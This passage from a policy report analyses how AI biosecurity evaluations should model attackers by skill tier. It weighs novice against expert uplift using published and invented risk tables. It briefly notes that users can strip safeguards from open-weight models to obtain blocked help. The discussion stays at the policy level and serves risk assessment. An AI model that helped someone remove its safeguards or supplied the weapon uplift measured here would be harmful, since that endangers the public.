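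Zhang wants evaluators to fix the profile before testing, much as medical researchers publish an analysis plan before a trial, so that it can determine details such as the number of attempts a model gets. Evaluators often count a model as successful if it solves a problem at least once in a set number of attempts. If each attempt has an independent 5% chance of success, the model would pass about 23% of the time with five attempts and over 99% of the time with 100. An evaluator who doesn't specify the attacker's time and budget has no principled way to choose the number of attempts.

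Developers' published policies rarely go into this much detail. Of the 12 that Zhang surveyed, three, from Cohere, NAVER and Nvidia, described no specific attacker for either weapons or cyberattacks. The coding company Magic was unusually precise about cyberattacks, specifying a talented computer science undergraduate who spends three months and $1 million on computing. Others used terms such as "low-skilled" or "well-resourced" without defining them.

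Vague descriptions make results hard to compare, because two companies may seem to measure the same risk while imagining different people. Zhang cites a study of six agencies that rate companies' environmental and social performance, each using attributes it chose itself. The correlations between their ratings ranged from 0.38 to 0.71, and differences in which attributes they covered explained 38% of the disagreement. Safety evaluations could diverge in the same way.

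Zhang wrote mainly for developers of open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download. These developers cannot withdraw a model after release or monitor its use, and skilled users can remove its safeguards. An attacker's ability to modify the model therefore matters as much as their knowledge of biology. Someone who can retrain the model may get help that its safeguards would block for an ordinary user.

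However, the taxonomy allows 12,500 profiles, far more than anyone could test. Many are implausible, such as an organization of 100 people with less than $1,000, but evaluators would still have to decide which few represent the rest. The levels also don't show where each attacker gets stuck, so evaluators need a separate account of the attack to choose the tests.

*STREAM (ChemBio)* (2025), a standard for reporting evaluations, shows how a developer could make that connection in a few sentences. Its sample text describes a small group with about $15,000 and at most an undergraduate degree in science or engineering. The text assumes that specialized laboratory techniques are a major barrier for such people, so a model that gave them doctoral-level advice in an accessible form would be concerning. Each test summary then names the type of attacker it concerns, so a reader who doubts that barrier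 can see which results to discount.

### Crossing attackers with steps

The threat models of Anterola and colleagues specify the target and the means of attack as well as the attacker, so they can distinguish cases that a profile of the attacker alone would combine. For example, the same expert team might need little help to attack one target and a great deal to attack another. Checking whether each step of an attack has a test also exposes gaps, such as the one at the late steps of a biological attack. But the number of scenarios grows quickly, since four types of attacker, three targets and three means would already give 36.

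Liu and colleagues recommend a similar structure for benchmarks, with tasks that match individual steps on a path to harm. The combined results can then help estimate a model's chance of completing the whole path. That estimate would describe an AI agent working alone. For a human attacker, the evaluator would also need to know which steps the person could do without the model.

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, makes a simpler division in *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026). Much like Sandbrink, it separates lowering barriers for less skilled people from raising the harm that sophisticated actors could cause. An evaluator with little time could at least report a separate judgment on each.

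### What a report by tier could look like

A report that breaks down results by tier could use a few of Zhang's profiles as rows and groups of steps from the Biothreat Benchmark Generation framework as columns. In this invented example, each cell gives the chance that an attacker completes those steps, first without the model and then with it.

| Attacker | Planning | Laboratory work | Designing a new agent | Scale-up |
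|---|---|---|---|---|
| Novice | 20% → 50% | 2% → 4% | Untested | Untested |
| Trained practitioner | 60% → 75% | 20% → 35% | Untested | Untested |
| Expert team | 95% → 97% | Untested | 5% → 20% | Untested |
| State program | Untested | Untested | Untested | Untested |

Novices gain most from the model in planning, but they would still almost always fail in the laboratory. Their chance of completing both tested steps rises fivefold, from 0.4% to 2%. Practitioners' chance slightly more than doubles, from 12% to about 26%, a much larger absolute increase. The expert team gains almost nothing in planning but becomes four times as likely to complete the design step.

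A single average for the six tested cells would be a gain of about 13 percentage points, which describes none of the three attackers well. If an evaluator counted the ten untested cells as showing no gain, the average would fall to about five points, and the model would look safer only because nobody had run the tests. Labeling those cells "untested" prevents this mistake and makes clear that the table provides no evidence about state programs.

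Few developers could fill in even this small table today. The pilot by Ackerman and colleagues covers more steps, but it would give only one row of ratings for an unspecified attacker. Trials with novices could fill part of the top row. The scale-up column would probably stay empty.

### The costs of separate results

Reporting by tier requires more work from experts, who are already scarce. The 15 experts in the pilot each reviewed about 200 to 400 answers, so testing a single model took about 3,000 to 6,000 reviews. Experts would need to judge an answer's accuracy only once, because it does not depend on who reads the answer, but they would have to judge completeness, acceptance and hazard separately for every type of attacker.

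Dividing people among tiers also makes each result less certain. Suppose that 40 participants try a model and none benefits. At 95% confidence, up to about 7% of similar people might still benefit. If the 40 are split into four groups of ten, the limit for each group rises to 26%. But the 7% limit is useful only if the 40 resemble the attackers of concern, and a mixture of novices and experts may not resemble either group. Running a trial the size of Reflection AI's for each of four tiers would take 80 people, and each estimate would still be as uncertain as that trial's result for novices.

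Detailed results are also more sensitive. Ackerman and colleagues withheld the details of four of the nine categories, and they withheld the ordered list of 117 tasks because it could serve as a blueprint for an attack. They left the pilot model unnamed because its low refusal rate could make the results useful to an attacker. A table of results by tier could be more dangerous, since it would show each kind of attacker where a particular model helps most. A developer could publish broad ratings and give the exact figures to vetted reviewers, but the public would then have less evidence for checking the developer's conclusion.

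The hardest problem to avoid is that several verdicts must lead to one decision about release. A single grade makes this look easier than it is. Ackerman and colleagues suggest that a developer could set a go or no-go rule, such as stopping a release if the cautious grade is C or lower. Their pilot shows that such a rule can be fragile, because the model they graded B+ would have failed if the conversion table's columns were used as labeled.

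A report by tier needs a different rule for when to require safeguards. A developer could require them whenever any tier's result crosses that tier's own limit, since averaging the tiers would hide the differences between them again. This rule would cause more false alarms, especially if each tier had few participants. It would be easier to apply to a model that people can use only through the developer's service, because the developer could restrict detailed laboratory help to verified scientists. The developer of an open-weight model can't do this, because everyone gets the same parameters and can try to remove the safeguards. A serious result in any tier therefore has to count against the whole release.

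## Which attacker should trigger concern first

A developer that can build only one good test suite has to choose whether to cover the bottlenecks that novices face or those that experts face. Some people want to track experts, who should be the first to benefit from a better model, while others want to track novices because there are far more of them.

### The argument for experts

Experts know what to ask a model and can judge its answers, so they can use an improvement as soon as it appears. Novices have to wait until the model can also make up for their not knowing what to ask or how to judge the answers. On this view, help to experts is an earlier sign of danger than help to novices. By the time novices succeed in a trial, people with partial expertise may have been using the same abilities for years. A developer could release several stronger models while waiting for novices to succeed,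 and treat each failed trial as reassurance. Past attackers also often had scientific training, as members of Aum Shinrikyo did.

The argument is weakest where it assumes that people who can use a model will gain from it. An expert who can judge every answer may already know most of them. The people who gain most can recognize a good answer but could not have produced it, which describes a biologist working outside their specialty better than a leading virologist.

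Anthropic's models reached the point of needing CB-1 protections in 2025 but remain below CB-2. This doesn't necessarily contradict the claim that experts gain first, because that claim is about two people attempting the same task, such as copying a known weapon, while CB-2 requires a new one.

Evaluators who test only whether a model helps with new weapons could therefore get their warning after the model has begun to help novices with existing ones. To get an early warning, they would have to test experts on established procedures, ideally comparing each expert's work with and without the model.

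### The argument for novices

The argument for worrying about novices first is that there are far more of them. Suppose that one person in a million would try to kill millions of people if they could. Among 300 million Americans, there would be about 300 such people. Among the roughly 200,000 Americans with a doctorate in biology, the expected number would be 0.2, or about a one in five chance that even one exists. An expert would have to be 1,500 times as dangerous as a novice for the two groups to pose the same risk.

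That is a high bar, but several differences between the groups multiply. The table below introduces them one at a time. The figures for laboratory skill and willingness to try are Righetti's guesses, and the figure for harm is invented.

| Assumption added | Novices | Experts | Greater risk |
|---|---|---|---|
| Equal malice and equal skill | 300 | 0.2 | Novices, by 1,500 times |
| 0.1% of novices and 20% of experts have the laboratory skill | 0.3 | 0.04 | Novices, by 7.5 times |
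| Experts are 30 times as likely to try | 0.3 | 1.2 | Experts, by 4 times |
| AI raises the skill figures to 1% and 40% | 3 | 2.4 | Novices, by 1.25 times |
| Each expert success does five times the harm | 3 | 12 | Experts, by 4 times |

The answer changes three times, each time because of an assumption that a reasonable person could accept or reject, so the question can't be settled by the large difference in numbers alone. The calculation also groups together everyone without a biology doctorate, although an engineer is much more likely than an average adult to learn laboratory work.

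A second reason to put novices first is that they can gain the most relative to where they start. Some experts already have the skill and a laboratory, so a model may change little for them. This matters because a developer is responsible for the risk its model adds, not for all the risk a group poses.

### Expected harm as a sum over tiers

Both arguments fit into one formula, which splits the number of attempts in the earlier risk formula into the number of people and their chance of trying:

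Expected harm per year = Σ nᵢ × tᵢ × sᵢ × hᵢ

For each actor tier i, n is the number of people or groups, t is the chance that one of them tries in a given year, s is the chance that an attempt succeeds, and h is the harm if it does. A human uplift trial measures only part of a model's effect on s.

A large relative gain for novices and a small one for a state program therefore can't be compared without estimates of the other terms. Suppose that novices together make one attempt a year, that a model raises their chance of success from one in 10,000 to one in 1,000, and that a success kills 10,000 people. The tenfold gain adds nine expected deaths a year. Now suppose that five states have programs, that a success would kill a million people, and that the model raises their chance of success from 50% to 55%. If each state has a 1% chance of using its weapon in a given year, this 1.1-fold gain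 adds 2,500 expected deaths a year. If that chance is instead one in 100,000, the gain adds 2.5.

The ranking depends on how likely a state is to use the weapon, which no test of an AI model measures. Chan and colleagues expect state programs to gain less in relative terms, but think even modest improvements could matter more in absolute terms when a program also has specialists, private data and advanced equipment.

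For states, the formula may also leave out the main danger, which is accidental or unauthorized release. *How I think about catastrophic biological risk part II* attributes more than 80% of the catastrophic risk from state programs to such releases, on the grounds that a government is unlikely to use such a weapon deliberately. If that is right, a model that helped a program make a more dangerous biological agent would add risk even if the state never meant to use the weapon. The essay assigns most of the overall risk to terrorists, because many people would be motivated to use the technology if it became widely available, but its author says the breakdown relies on "vibes and heuristics".

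### Published estimates by tier

Righetti's 2025 report gives the most detailed public estimate by level of training. It covers individuals and groups of up to five people who try to start an epidemic, and compares the present with a scenario in which AI coaches people in laboratory work and planning. In that scenario, a trial finds that AI raises by ten percentage points the share of people with bachelor's degrees in science, technology, engineering or mathematics who can synthesize a virus.

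| | Laboratory biologists with doctorates | Science and technology graduates | Others |
|---|---|---|---|
| People worldwide with enough money to try | 150,000 | 20 million | 200 million |
| Share with the laboratory skill | 20% → 40% | 1% → 11% | 0.1% → 1% |
| Share of those who would succeed outside a trial | 67% | 26% | 26% |
| Number per million who try each year | 0.3 → 0.3 | 0.03 → 0.06 | 0.01 → 0.02 |
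| Successful attacks per 1,000 years | 6 → 12 | 1.6 → 34 | 0.5 → 10 |

The last row is the product of the rows above it. Righetti ran simulations instead, so his figures differ somewhat, but the three groups rank in the same order for the present. (His summary labels the third row as the share of people caught or stopped, but he uses it in his calculations as the share who succeed.) He gives each successful attack a 20% chance of causing an epidemic with more than 10,000 deaths. Overall, he estimates the annual chance of such an epidemic would rise from 0.15% to about 1%.

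This table supports both sides of the dispute. Laboratory biologists account for about three-quarters of the present risk, despite being less than 0.1% of the people counted. But graduates account for two-thirds of the increase in risk, and biologists for only about an eighth. A developer would look at biologists to learn who poses the most risk today, and at graduates to learn where its model adds the most.

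However, the scenario partly assumes this result. The trial it describes would measure only the gain for graduates. Righetti judged that biologists' success would double, and that graduates would become twice as likely to try once they learned that AI improved their chances. If graduates were no more likely to try, the increase for them would be about half as large, though still the largest of the three.

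The figures for willingness to try are the least certain. Righetti gives biologists the highest rate, between 0.03 and 3 per million, because they are more aware that such an attack is possible and more likely to expect success. Graduates would already pose more risk than biologists today if the lowest figure were right, while biologists would account for most of the risk even in the AI scenario if the highest were. Public records help little, because authorities may not publicize foiled or abandoned plots. For one toxin, the records imply about 0.3 incidents a year in the United States, but some specialists told Righetti that the true number of people with such intentions was above ten.

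The chance that someone will attempt an attack can also change for reasons unrelated to a new model. According to *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk* (2026), more frequent non-great-power conflicts would probably increase the expected harm from catastrophic terrorism. A ranking of attackers that was right in a peaceful year could therefore be wrong a few years later if conflict increases.

Righetti also drew on a 2025 survey by the Forecasting Research Institute, which asked biology experts and superforecasters (people with a strong record of accurate predictions) about the annual chance of a human-caused biological catastrophe. The median expert put it at 0.3%. That rose to 1.5% if AI matched a top team of virologists on troubleshooting questions, and to 2.3% if AI let a tenth of non-experts make a virus and helped them with materials and planning. For superforecasters, the figures were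 0.38%, 0.7% and 3%.

Both groups therefore saw more risk in a model proven to help novices than in one that matched experts on an exam. This supports putting novices first less strongly than it seems to, because the novice condition was about what people achieve with AI, while the expert condition was only about what a model can answer. A fairer comparison would have used a trial in which experts performed much better with a model than without one.

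The forecasters also underestimated AI progress. According to *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025), 46 experts predicted that AI would not match top virology teams at troubleshooting until after 2030, but later testing found that it already had. This error is a reason to distrust any schedule in which one tier benefits well before another, though the forecasters may still be right about which tier matters more.

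Anterola and colleagues estimate that public access to a model like Mythos Preview could add about $68 billion a year in harm from cyberattacks, before allowing for better defenses. About $50 billion of that comes from the two least skilled of their five attacker tiers. They call the dominance of these tiers a modeling choice rather than a finding, so the estimate does not show that novices matter most, even in cybersecurity. They give no figures for attempted biological attacks or the resulting casualties.

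### How the number of steps changes the ranking

Sandberg and Nelson (2020), in *Who Should We Fear More*, asked whether the many people with few resources or the few powerful actors pose the greater biological risk. They assumed that power is very unequally distributed and that more powerful actors are more likely to complete each step of an attack. In their model, an attack with many steps is likely to come from a powerful actor, even though weaker actors are far more numerous. As the number of steps falls, weaker actors can quickly become the more likely attackers.

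The 300 novices and 0.2 experts of the earlier sum illustrate why. Suppose a novice has a 10% chance of success at each step and an expert has a 50% chance. Experts then account for about two-thirds of the expected successes if the task has five steps, but novices account for about 70% if it has four. Each extra step multiplies an expert's advantage by five, so removing a single step for everyone reverses the ranking. Either AI or a commercial kit could remove a step in this way.

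Montague (2023) summarizes the paper differently, as arguing that weak actors collectively pose most of the danger, and notes that one especially hard step might overturn that argument. This summary fits only attacks with few steps. The point about a hard step still matters, because Sandberg and Nelson found that the most difficult step is the main limit on what actors can do. If a model makes the easy steps easier but not the hardest one, powerful actors are likely to remain the greater risk.

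### When experts would not gain first

The claim that experts gain first fails for a model that teaches beginners what experts already know. Such a model might explain basic technique, watch the work through a camera and correct mistakes. A doctoral biologist might gain almost nothing from this coaching. Anterola and colleagues cite LabOS, a system that connects AI agents to smart glasses and robots to assist people during laboratory work.

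Righetti's scenario only partly illustrates this, because he assumes that biologists gain too. If their success rate instead stayed at 20% while the other two groups improved as he describes, the total would rise from about eight successful attacks per 1,000 years to about 51. A suite that tested only help to experts would show no change, even though the risk had grown sixfold.

An ordinary improvement in reliability can cause the same problem. Suppose a task depends on 20 pieces of advice, all of which have to be right, and a model is right 90% of the time. A novice who cannot spot errors completes the task 12% of the time. An expert who catches and corrects nine errors in ten completes it 82% of the time. If the model's accuracy improves to 99%, the novice's success rate rises to 82%, but the expert's rises only to 98%.

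Experts gain first in this example because even the weaker model helps them a lot. But their results then have little room to improve, just as novices begin to catch up. A test of experts would give an early warning and then stop giving useful information about novices. To use the early warning, a developer would have to know how long the gap between the two groups lasts, and nobody has measured it.

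Most people give up, which Righetti gives as another reason to expect novices to gain late. He estimates that, of those who put in at least a month of effort, about 32% would continue for three months, 16% for six and 8% for a year. The median forecaster in the survey gave graduates a 0.8% chance of success after three months, 3.5% after six and 7% after twelve. Most of the successes would therefore come from the few who kept going for a year. To raise the whole group's success rate, a model would have to get people to succeed within three to six months, which is much harder than helping someone already prepared to spend a year.

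This makes coaching demanding but not impossible, and affects how to test for it. Hong and colleagues gave participants eight weeks, which is too short to observe the persistent people who currently matter most.

### Choosing one tier

Going by Righetti's figures, a developer with only one test suite should track people who have a science or technology degree but no doctorate in laboratory biology. This group is large enough for a gain in skill to matter, and trained enough to act on good advice. Choosing it only partly supports the case for focusing on novices, because most of the 300 million people in the simple sum fall outside it. The group does fit the attackers described in OpenAI's High and Anthropic's CB-1 thresholds.

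The suite should include practical work as well as written questions and run long enough to show whether graduates can succeed within three to six months. Tests with experts on established procedures would probably give an earlier warning but would miss a coaching model altogether. If a developer can add anything, a small trial with experts would be sensible, because it covers the period before graduates begin to succeed.

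The choice depends on treating lone attackers as the main concern, which some specialists reject. Mauroni, in *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech*, quotes Rebecca Hersman, a former director of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, the coauthor of the 2020 model. They think the focus on a "lone wolf virus terrorist" leaves states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined". Righetti's estimate can't show whether they are right, because it excludes states and any group as large as the one that worked on Aum Shinrikyo's weapons.

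Better AI tests would not resolve this disagreement, which is mostly about who would attempt an attack and how much harm they would do. Righetti suggests that government agencies with private information may be able to reduce the uncertainty about intent. If an agency knew of many more plots by trained scientists than are on the public record, it would have good reason to ask developers to first test how much AI helps experts.
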